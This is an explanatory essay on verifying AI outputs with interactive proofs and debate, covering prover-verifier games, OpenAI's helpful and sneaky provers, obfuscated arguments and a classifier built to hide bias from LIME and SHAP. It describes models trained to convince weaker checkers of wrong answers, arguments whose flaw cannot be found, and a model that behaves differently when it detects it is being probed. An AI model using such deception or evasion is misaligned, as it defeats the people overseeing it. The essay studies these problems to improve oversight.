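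Computing how Merlin will react to each change in Arthur takes a lot of work, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation to look for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They then checked whether they had found a good equilibrium by freezing Arthur and continuing to optimise Merlin against him.

In one task, Arthur had to tell the colour of a plus sign hidden in a picture of 10 × 10 red and blue squares. He could look at only part of the picture, so he needed Merlin to tell him where to look. Merlin learned to send the position of the plus, or, when the colour was wrong, the position of whatever patch looked most like the plus he was claiming. The frozen Arthur accepted every true claim and rejected every false one from the newly optimised Merlin. When the researchers optimised the messages directly, his score on false claims fell only to 0.99.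 An Arthur trained with a Merlin who always cooperated accepted every true claim too, but he scored zero on false ones. (The tables label this score "precision" and their captions "specificity", the share of false claims rejected. Only the second can be zero when Arthur accepts all true claims.)

The cooperative Arthur looks perfect until a prover lies to him, so accuracy during training is a poor guide to whether he will reject false proofs. But the frozen Arthur's results show only measured soundness, the weakest of the four strengths. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that he might accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

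### Longer conversations and the worst input

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that, for some problems that have a valid proof protocol, being an equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

The loss functions are part of the difficulty, because a low average error can hide inputs on which Arthur is always wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score both players by Arthur's error on the worst input whose answer is yes and on the worst input whose answer is no. Arthur's loss is the sum of these two errors, while Merlin's loss is lower when the first is small and the second is large. They also let the conversation run for many rounds. The approximate equilibria in which Arthur moves first are then exactly the valid interactive proofs, provided the problem has one.

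Their framework covers several earlier designs as well, and they compare what each could prove with ideal players:

| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Claims it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game of 2021 | 1 | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier, where a helpful or hostile prover selects features | 2 | one message | MA |
| Debate between provers with opposite aims | 2 | many rounds | PSPACE |
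| Neural interactive proof | 1 | many rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with separated provers | 2 | many rounds | NEXP |

They also describe versions of the last two that penalise Merlin for revealing anything beyond the answer.

These classes are of little use for predicting what trained networks will do, because training has to find the equilibrium and nobody can compute the worst error over all inputs. One remedy is to train a third network to search for inputs on which Arthur fails. The experiments used ordinary average losses instead.

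In the first experiment, networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices each were isomorphic. Only the neural interactive proof with one prover did better than Arthur could without useful help. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy it allows, in which Arthur picks a random vertex in one graph and Merlin has to find a matching vertex in the other. Arthur cannot use this strategy in the 2021 game because he sends no messages, and it seems to be harder to learn with two provers.

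The second experiment used language models. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct Python solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them. GPT-4o played Merlin and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played Arthur, who had to decide whether a program was correct. After eight rounds of training, the neural interactive proofs with one and two provers raised Arthur's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained to judge alone. To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test item ten times and counted the items Arthur got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than the lone verifier, and the two-prover version had the fewest.

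Part of the gain probably came from a weak baseline. Arthur began by rejecting too often, and training him only on conversations in which he had guessed right made him reject even more. When the researchers replaced some of his guesses with the correct label, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the effect on the interactive protocols was small and mixed. This replacement also improved every protocol's score on the items where Arthur always failed.

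The count of such items is closer to worst-case soundness than an average is, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers the team trained. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety and are weaker than the interactive proofs used in cryptography. They add that the training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, a skill that might also work on people.

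### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier smaller than the prover.

Arthur now judges a written solution instead of answering the question himself. One network plays two versions of Merlin, depending on its prompt. The helpful version is rewarded for correct solutions that Arthur finds convincing, and the sneaky version for incorrect ones that he finds convincing. Each version always gets a higher reward for the kind of solution it is meant to write than for the other kind, however convincing. Without this rule, the sneaky version could get rewarded for writing good, correct solutions. In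 each round, the team first trained Arthur on solutions from earlier provers and then trained Merlin against the new Arthur.

The comparison was with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. Training with the verifier produced solutions that were easier to follow, at some cost in accuracy: the helpful prover ended up between the original model and the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this cost a legibility tax. Over the rounds of training,

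- the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions correctly more often;
- the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people judged its solutions correctly less often;
- the verifier became harder to fool, including by attacks unlike those it had met in training.

The first and third results support the idea that a small model can stand in for a human checker during training. Less encouragingly, the second shows that people's measured soundness got worse as the sneaky prover improved, because they, unlike Arthur, had not trained against it. The method helps readers who know that a solution comes from the helpful prover, but readers who can't rule out the sneaky prover face more convincing deceptions than before.

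The study's formal definition requires soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, and the theorem linking the game to that definition assumes that this family contains every deterministic prover. Trained language models don't meet that condition. The experiments test a limited set of attacks, so they too give only measured soundness. They also depend on answer keys, which don't exist for problems nobody has solved.

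*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The first learns only to solve problems, so the need for clarity doesn't make its answers less accurate. The second, a translator, rewrites the finished solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. The translator doesn't correct wrong answers, though, so the verifier still has to find the mistake in the rewritten solution.

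### Language models that check without training

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) skipped the training and told two existing language models to play Merlin and Arthur. Merlin picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims. Arthur accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim he trusts least, and Merlin may then defend his answer or change it. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if Arthur accepts it and Merlin never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues say the formal guarantees of soundness and completeness don't carry over, because both models make mistakes and no theorem bounds their errors.

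They tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Merlin and Arthur | Answers reported | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |

These figures also give an estimate of how often Arthur lets a wrong answer through, which is closer to soundness than the accuracy of reported answers is. With the Claude pair, about 12% of all questions ended in a reported wrong answer and about 11% in a withheld wrong answer, so Arthur passed just over half of the wrong answers. With the GPT pair, he passed about 5% of the wrong answers but withheld nearly half of the correct ones. The 5% estimate rests on very few errors, since the set has only 198 questions and the 97.6% accuracy of reported answers corresponds to two wrong answers out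 of 85.

The separation did not hold on harder material. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, the answers accepted by some weaker pairs were no more accurate than the rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. An Arthur without knowledge of the subject can apparently judge an argument by the wrong features, and a user would need to test the pair on questions with known answers to detect this.

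In these tests Merlin was trying to be right, so they measure average-case reliability with one cooperative prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) added two tests in which Merlin was instructed to defend a wrong answer. Arthur rejected most of these defences. This is some evidence of measured soundness against a prover prompted to defend wrong answers, but the tests did not include a prover trained to convince Arthur.

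### When the checker is a person who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues mainly study a human Arthur with limited time. The person may get a check wrong, which a classical verifier never does, and an honest model may fail to supply what the person asked for. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it at the first failed check or when the permitted rounds run out. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

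Someone has to supply upper limits on how often a false claim can pass each kind of check and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given these limits, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level δ, even if Merlin has unlimited computing power and adapts to the conversation. If enough rounds are available, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. The rounds need not be independent.

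Suppose a person uses Freivalds' check on a claimed matrix product. A false product passes a perfectly executed check at most half the time. If the person gets at most 2% of checks wrong, it passes at most 52% of the time, and a true product passes at least 98% of the time if the model always answers adequately:

| Checks that must pass | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
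|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

A perfect verifier can repeat a check any number of times. When a person does the checking, each repetition also makes it more likely that a true claim fails by accident, and fatigue may raise the error rate.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each test has a 1/20 chance of finding the problem. If the organiser makes errors in 1% of tests, a faulty schedule passes a test up to 96% of the time. The organiser needs 74 tests to push false acceptance below 5%, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of acceptance is then only about 48%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable. Random checks help a fallible person most when a false claim fails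 a large share of them, as in Freivalds' check.

Small checks can also help because they are easier to carry out than one large one. In an example with matrix products, Zhang and colleagues show that five random checks can meet both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. The result depends on how difficult each task is for a person, which they assumed rather than measured.

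This is worst-case soundness only if the limits on human error hold after every possible conversation. If a persuasive Merlin could raise the person's error rate from 2% to 50%, the bound for Freivalds' check would rise to 100% and the guarantee would disappear. The sneaky solutions at OpenAI suggest that a prover can influence how often people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles, so they did not measure human error.

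## What if the answer depends on human judgement?

Language models can draft contracts that run to thousands of clauses, but whether a clause is acceptable depends on what a competent person would say. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this case to show what earlier protocols can't check. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions, so every passage matters, but training the model would be far too expensive if a lawyer had to read every draft in full.

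Suppose a lawyer would judge each of a contract's 10,000 clauses acceptable or unacceptable. Arthur would need a formula for these verdicts to complete the last step of the sum-check protocol, and nobody has one. Nobody has a formula for web search results either. Researchers therefore model such sources as oracles, and IP = PSPACE fails relative to some oracles. Merlin is a trained model here, and he may be able to predict most of the verdicts because his training data includes a great deal of human judgement. Arthur has to pay the lawyer for each verdict, so a useful protocol must let him request only a few.

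### Two provers who disagree

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover with the opposite aim. The two provers play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose Alice claims that exactly 9,400 of the 10,000 clauses are acceptable. She states a count for each half of the contract, and Arthur checks that the two add up to 9,400. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most 14 splits they disagree about a single clause, and the lawyer reads only that clause. If Alice's total and all her later counts are true, Bob can never lead her to a false claim.

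In the sum-check protocol, nobody tells Arthur which half is false, so he has to use a random point, where the oracle has no answer. Here Bob picks the false half, so the debate needs no random point and ends at a real clause, which the lawyer can judge.

The same halving works for any computation with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and the dispute narrows to a single step, as it did between the two cloud servers. This takes polynomially many rounds. Arthur then checks that step himself, asking the oracle if the step is an oracle query. Debates with ideal players therefore cover PSPACE whatever the oracle is, but they can't cover more, for the same reason that interactive proofs can't.

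These results assume that both debaters play perfectly. Whether trained models would come close depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical question. In their one experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only six of them. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the classifier was a small network and every revealed pixel was genuine, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a lawyer would judge persuasive prose.

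### Debaters with limited time

An honest Alice may have to carry out half of the 2¹⁰⁰ steps to state what the memory contains at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed debates in which the honest debater wins using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every question for the lawyer, every verdict she expects and every step that combines the verdicts. Bob names one line that he considers wrong. Arthur looks only at that line and the lines it depends on. If the line contains a verdict, he asks the lawyer the corresponding question. For a computation of T steps, both debaters need about T·log T steps, while Arthur requests a constant number of verdicts regardless of T. The participants can also cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate with each other.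 With language models, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking the question.

Lawyers don't always agree, so a second version lets each verdict be random. Alice states the probability that a lawyer would accept a clause. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, add the two, and drop the whole-number part. Alice records "acceptable" if the result is at most her stated probability. Neither can control the outcome as long as the other's number is random. If Bob objects to a stated probability, Arthur estimates the true one by asking many lawyers.

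The number of lawyers Arthur needs depends on how sensitive the final answer is to their verdicts. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every verdict's probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final yes by at most Kδ. Arthur then needs on the order of K² verdicts. A computation that picks one clause at random and returns its verdict has K = 1. One that requires all 10,000 clauses to pass has K = 10,000 when each is certain to pass, because lowering each probability by a tiny δ lowers the chance that all of them pass by about 10,000δ. K² is then 100 million, far more than the number of clauses. The constant factor is also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed verdict about 20 million times, because Arthur has to measure its probability to within 1/600. The protocol wasn't designed to minimise this number, but even a direct estimate of that precision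 takes about a million samples.

Both versions require an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. They also assume that the debaters predict human verdicts very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models' abilities.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If Alice writes out every step, the halving debate loses its main advantage, which is that she explains only the part Bob disputes. But without a full transcript, a dishonest Alice can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

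Alice claims that a number N is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Bob can run a fast test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, which shows that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. To identify the false one reliably in every round, Bob would have to factor N, which nobody knows how to do for numbers of this size. If he guesses, he has a 10% chance of being right in each round, and after one wrong guess Alice is defending a true claim.

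Alice can use the same trick with a contract. She may claim that no combination of clauses opens a loophole and sort the combinations into ten groups. Bob has good reason to believe that a loophole exists but cannot find it. Such arguments also arose in Barnes's tests of debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. In each round:

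1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The protocol draws true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out what this implies for the current claim. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size, and if she was wrong, she loses.
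4. Alice picks the subclaim with which the debate continues.

In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more about the subclaims than Bob's estimates reflect.

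The main theorem shows that for any Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she can hardly distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly consulting Alice's strategy and correcting his estimates, so her strategy must be fixed before his. The guarantee is an average over a stated distribution of questions, so a dishonest Alice may do much better on individual questions.

### What the estimator costs

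An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and her argument must not depend too heavily on any of them. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. "All ten chapters of the contract are sound" has ρ = 10, because an error in any chapter overturns it. "Most studies support the drug" has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail to overturn it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

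Alice loses even with a true claim if she has no stable way to split it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the safe side, because Bob cannot tell her argument from an obfuscated one.

With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), up to small exceptions. A dishonest one gets on average at most her share of correct answers times that amount, plus an error η. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 the honest payoff is 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that for the comparison to mean anything. Bob's size, however, may have to grow like

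q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. With ten subclaims per step, q·2^(3q) alone is about ten billion and 1/η² is above 16 million, whereas the fully written argument has only 100,000 final steps. The bound beats writing everything out only for much deeper arguments, and only if ρ² is below q. For ρ = 4 that means at least 17 subclaims per step, which pushes 2^(3q) above 10¹⁵. A trained Bob might manage with far less, but the theorem does not promise it.

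### Why one prover is not enough in general

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when Arthur can do without the second prover. He can't always do so when the computation queries a random oracle, an idealised hash function whose answers are independent random bits. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, that no succinct argument in this model, meaning one with a short proof that Arthur can check quickly, can cover all such computations.

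The contract example shows why. Suppose the question is whether the number of acceptable clauses is even. Merlin can reverse the answer by lying about one clause. If Arthur asks the lawyer about 100 clauses, he misses the lie 99% of the time, and the other verdicts don't help him because no formula connects them to the false one. A protocol with one prover therefore needs either a result that stays valid despite a few lies or an oracle whose answers are connected to one another.

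### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If an early answer determines later questions, only the answers that someone altered count toward this fraction, not the questions that changed as a result.

Suppose a contract passes if at least 90% of its clauses are acceptable, and this one has only 8,600 acceptable clauses out of 10,000. To make it pass, Merlin has to falsify at least 400 verdicts, or 4% of them. The simplest protocol is an argument rather than an interactive proof:

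1. Merlin writes down every question and verdict and sends a short hash that commits him to the whole list.
2. He proves, with a succinct argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that the committed list leads to a pass.
3. Arthur picks 2/ε entries at random. Merlin reveals them, and the lawyer confirms or rejects each verdict.

If ε = 4% and Arthur picks 50 clauses, he misses all 400 lies with probability 13%. If he picks 339, that probability falls below one in a million. As in Freivalds' check, Merlin has to commit before Arthur chooses at random.

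Replacing the hash takes more work if soundness must hold against a Merlin with unlimited computing power. If no question depends on an earlier verdict, Merlin and Arthur can run an interactive proof of proximity on the list of verdicts. When the claim is false, the true list is far from every list that would support it, and the proof catches such cases. At the end, Arthur needs to read a few entries. Merlin sends them, the lawyer checks the verdicts, and the protocol for layered circuits shows that the questions were the right ones.

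This fails if questions depend on earlier verdicts. Suppose the lawyer first rules on the contract's definitions, and those rulings determine what Arthur should ask about each later clause. The proximity proof shows only that the later questions fit some list of rulings close to the true one. Many lists are close, so Merlin could choose the one that helps him most after seeing what Arthur wants to know.

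Merlin therefore has to send a checksum of each level's list at the start. For lists with at most one wrong entry, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its position. The list 1, 0, 1, 1 has the checksum (3, 8). Changing its first entry gives (2, 7), and changing its third gives (2, 5). Lists that differ from the original in at most one place all have different checksums, so at most one of them matches the checksum Merlin sent. The checksum's length has to grow in proportion to the number of errors it must tolerate.

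Merlin then works backwards, first proving that the verdicts lead to the claimed result. Next he proves that the last level's questions follow from the earlier rulings, and he continues this way back to the first level, whose questions depend only on the text of the contract. At each level, Arthur reads a few entries and the lawyer confirms them.

### An oracle with a formula behind it

The other exception does not require robustness. Arthur needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that he can query at any point of a finite field.

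Suppose the oracle is O(x) = x² modulo 101 and a computation queries O(3) and O(5). Merlin commits to a polynomial for the questions, G(z) = 1 + 2z, which equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. He also commits to a polynomial for the answers, which should be F(z) = O(G(z)), and proves that the computation accepts with these answers. To report 26 instead of 25 for O(5), he can add z − 1 to the true F. Arthur then draws z = 10 at random, and Merlin has to reveal G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 46. Arthur makes a single query and gets O(21) = 37, which doesn't match 46, so he rejects. When the field is large, this test almost always detects a false F.

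Chen and colleagues suggest databases, or even the web, as examples, because any table of zeros and ones extends to a low-degree polynomial. But someone Arthur trusts has to evaluate that polynomial at a random point, which generally means going through the whole table. The owner of a database could do this, but a lawyer can't, so the method does not apply to human verdicts.

### Which assumption is easier to accept?

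The table gives the number of oracle queries Arthur makes, up to constant factors. In the rows with σ, he accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

| Protocol | Oracle queries | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a full transcript | constant | one honest debater, fixed verdicts |
| The same with random verdicts | K² | one honest debater, small K |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 per debate | stable argument, strong estimator |
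| One prover, no dependent questions | σ/ε | ε-robust computation |
| One prover, d levels of questions | σd/ε, times logarithmic factors | ε-robust computation |
| One prover with a hash | 1/ε | ε-robust, prover with limited computing power |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | 1 | the oracle is a polynomial, prover with limited computing power |

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them honest, and an incentive for them to oppose each other. Equal ability matters less than they suggest when Alice has to write out a full transcript, because an honest debater who can check every line beats any opponent. Honesty is the more serious problem, because Arthur accepts a false line if Bob keeps quiet about it. Training rewards Bob for pointing out false lines, but no theorem guarantees that a trained model will do so.

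With a single prover, the assumption concerns the task rather than the model's motives, so people can examine it before they run the protocol. But the contract that motivated this work does not satisfy it. If every clause has to be right, one bad clause among 10,000 makes the contract fail, and 339 random checks miss that clause 97% of the time. Even the 90% rule isn't robust near its threshold. If 8,950 clauses are acceptable, Merlin needs only 50 lies to reach 90%, and 339 checks miss them all about 18% of the time. Arthur can be nearly certain only that more than 86% of the clauses are acceptable.

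Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority verdict, could make many tasks robust. This guards against random mistakes, but it doesn't help against a Merlin who chooses where to lie. If five lawyers judge each clause, he can hide the bad clause by falsifying three verdicts out of 50,000, a smaller share than the one in 10,000 he would have to falsify with a single lawyer. With more lawyers, the share falls towards one in 20,000. Arthur would then need about 40,000 verdicts, four times as many as if he asked one lawyer about every clause. The paper leaves open whether some other kind of redundancy works.

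Inconsistent human judgement can also make Arthur reject an honest Merlin. The single-prover protocols treat the lawyer as a fixed function, and Arthur rejects at the first mismatch. If the lawyer's verdict differs from Merlin's correct prediction on 2% of clauses, Arthur will reject an honest Merlin 64% of the time when he checks 50 clauses. To avoid this, Arthur would have to allow some mismatches, which the published protocols do not do.

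For the contract with one bad clause, only the debate with a full transcript keeps the lawyer's work small, provided that Bob reports the clause and the lawyer judges it correctly. Arthur could add random checks to such a debate with little extra work. If Bob stayed silent, these checks would probably miss a single bad clause, but they would catch a contract with hundreds of them.

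## What would it mean to certify an explanation, and how hard is it?

An explanation of a classifier's decision is a claim, so Arthur can ask Merlin to prove it. How hard that is depends on what the explanation claims. A bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans might tell an applicant any of the following:

- These facts about you fix the decision, whatever else your application contains.
- These facts make the decision probable.
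- No smaller set of facts does.
- These earlier customers in the training data caused the decision.
- We ran a standard explanation algorithm, and this is what it returned.

The bank can prove the last claim even if all the others are false.

### A classifier with three features

Suppose the bank lends to everyone without debts, and to people with debts only if they have a regular income and savings. Anna has debts, a regular income and savings, so the bank approves her loan. To explain the decision, we can fix some of her features and let the others vary. The fixed features are a sufficient reason if every way of filling in the others (every completion) leads to the same decision.

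| Anna's features held fixed | Completions approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| income | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| savings | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| debts | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| income, savings | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| income, debts | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| savings, debts | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Income and savings together are Anna's smallest sufficient reason. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses the same three-bit rule as an illustration and also defines a weaker notion of sufficiency. A set of features is δ-relevant if at least a fraction δ of its completions lead to the same decision, so Anna's income alone is 0.75-relevant. Fixing more features can make the decision less certain. If we fix Anna's debts as well as her income, the share falls from 75% to 50%.

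### How hard each claim is to settle

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features. The first kind includes decision trees and binary decision diagrams that test no feature twice on the same path.

| Claim | Trees and diagrams | One-layer networks | Deeper ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
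| Changing at most k features would reverse the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| These features fix the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Some set of at most k features fixes it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂-complete |
| Exactly this many completions are approved | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions, such as the solutions of a formula.

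A one-layer network adds up points. Suppose it gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four features and approves anyone with at least 6. For an applicant who has all four features, the worst completion lacks every feature we have not fixed. The 4-point feature alone is therefore not a sufficient reason, but the 4-point and 3-point features together are. Taking features from most points to fewest always finds a smallest sufficient reason. Counting the approved completions is harder because it means counting the combinations of points that reach the threshold, but fast methods can approximate this count.

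Counting approved completions is easy for trees and diagrams, because the share at a node that tests a free feature is the average of the shares at its two successors. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often regard as the most interpretable kind of model.

Sufficient reasons are hard to check for deeper networks because these networks can compute any logical formula, using max(0, 1 − x) for "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) for "x and y". If a network computes a formula and outputs 0 when all variables are 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking sufficient reasons is therefore at least as hard as confirming that a formula has no solution, even for networks with only a few layers.

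The claim "some set of k features fixes the decision" has the Σ₂ form, since it says that there is a set w for which every completion r gives the same decision. "No smaller set does" is the negation of such a claim. Merlin can refute a false sufficient reason by sending one completion that reverses the decision, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of every true one. If a two-message protocol could prove every true one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

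Claims about probability are harder still. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, for general Boolean functions, deciding whether some set of at most k features is δ-relevant is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP machine can solve with an oracle that answers exact questions about majorities. For decision trees, the same problem is only in NP, according to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021).

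### A proof exists, but who can give it?

All of these claims are in PSPACE, so by IP = PSPACE they have interactive proofs if Arthur knows the network. To prove that some features fix a decision, Merlin and Arthur rewrite the network as a logical circuit and give every gate its own variable. They then write a formula that is true when each gate variable equals its gate's output, the chosen features keep their values, and the decision is reversed. Each input to the network determines all the gate variables, so the formula has exactly as many solutions as there are completions that reverse the decision. Merlin can use the sum-check protocol to prove that this number is 0.

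As with sum-check in general, the difficulty is how much the honest Merlin has to compute. If a network has 100 yes-or-no features and the explanation fixes ten, going through every completion means checking 2⁹⁰ of them. Merlin may do much better on a network with a simple structure, but a method that ran in polynomial time for every network could also count the solutions of any Boolean formula in polynomial time. The doubly efficient proofs for running a network don't help, because each one verifies the output on a single input.

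### What sampling settles without a prover

If Arthur accepts an approximate answer, he can often do without Merlin. Suppose he wants to know whether ten given features make a decision at least 90% probable, and he accepts either answer if the true probability is between 80% and 90%. He draws random values for the other features, runs the network on each draw and checks whether the decision stays the same at least 85% of the time. Wäldchen and colleagues show that 2·ln 3/γ² draws keep the probability of error below one third, where γ is the width of the range in which he accepts either answer. For γ = 0.1 that is 220 draws, and about 2,800 draws bring the probability of error below one in a million. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network.

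In a Merlin-Arthur proof that a set of at most k features makes the decision probable, Merlin names the features and Arthur checks them by sampling. But an honest Merlin may be unable to find such a set, even if it is allowed to be much larger than necessary. To see why, take a formula with 100 variables and replace each variable with an "and" of ten new bits. Add a million extra bits, and let the classifier output 1 if the formula is true or all the extra bits are 1. The input to explain is all ones.

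If the formula has a solution, Merlin can fix the ten bits for each variable that is 1 in the solution. Each of the other variables is an "and" of ten random bits, so it is almost always 0. Fixing at most 1,000 bits therefore makes the output 1 with probability above 90%. If the formula has no solution, Merlin has to fix at least 999,999 of the extra bits to reach 50%. A method that always came within a factor of 900 of the smallest set could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution. By adding more extra bits, Wäldchen and colleagues rule out every approximation factor of the form d^(1−α), where d is the number of features and α > 0, unless P = NP. Simply fixing all the features achieves a factor of d. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this hardness result is for the worst case, and that people regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice.

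Sampling also does little to show that no smaller set of features would suffice, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of 100. It cannot show that the features fix a decision completely either. If one in a billion ways of filling in the remaining features reverses the decision, 2,800 draws will almost certainly miss it.

### Which completions are realistic?

The 75% for Anna's income is calculated as if all combinations of savings and debts were equally common. Suppose that of 100 real applicants with a regular income, 5 have no debts, 15 have both debts and savings, and 80 have debts but no savings. The bank would approve only 20 of them, so the chance of approval given a regular income would be 20% rather than 75%.

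The precision of a feature is the probability that an input drawn from the real distribution has the class the feature is said to indicate, given that the input contains the feature. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses the true class in this definition, not the classifier's output, so a feature can have high precision even if the classifier ignores it.

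If a feature is common, Arthur can estimate its precision by counting labelled examples. If it occurs in one input out of 10,000, he needs about 2.2 million examples to find 220 that contain it. The exact pixels in a patch of one photo may not occur in any other photo he has. He could fill in the remaining pixels at random, but the result would be noise, and a classifier's behaviour on noise is weak evidence of its behaviour on photos. He could also train a generative model to fill in the pixels realistically, but according to the 2024 paper, no approach so far bounds the quality of such models.

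This is a harder obstacle than computing time, because even a Merlin with unlimited computing power can't remove it. He could send Arthur a description of the distribution, but Arthur would have to check it against his own data. For a distribution over all images with 784 black or white pixels, that identity test would need about 2³⁹² examples. To avoid needing so many, a protocol has to rely on some assumption about the data or establish only a weaker claim.

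### How an explanation can hide a bias

LIME, a widely used explanation algorithm, also relies on artificial inputs. It generates random variations of the input, runs the classifier on them and fits a linear rule to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The rule's coefficients are the explanation. If we fit such a rule to all eight possible loan applicants, weighted equally, the coefficients are +0.25 each for income and savings and −0.75 for debts.

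Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a biased classifier that looks harmless when explained with LIME or SHAP, another common method. The artificial inputs these methods use usually look different from real ones, so the builder can add a detector to distinguish them. The classifier applies a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to artificial ones. For example, a bank could reject real applicants because of their postcode but judge artificial ones by income, and LIME's output would show that income matters and postcode does not.

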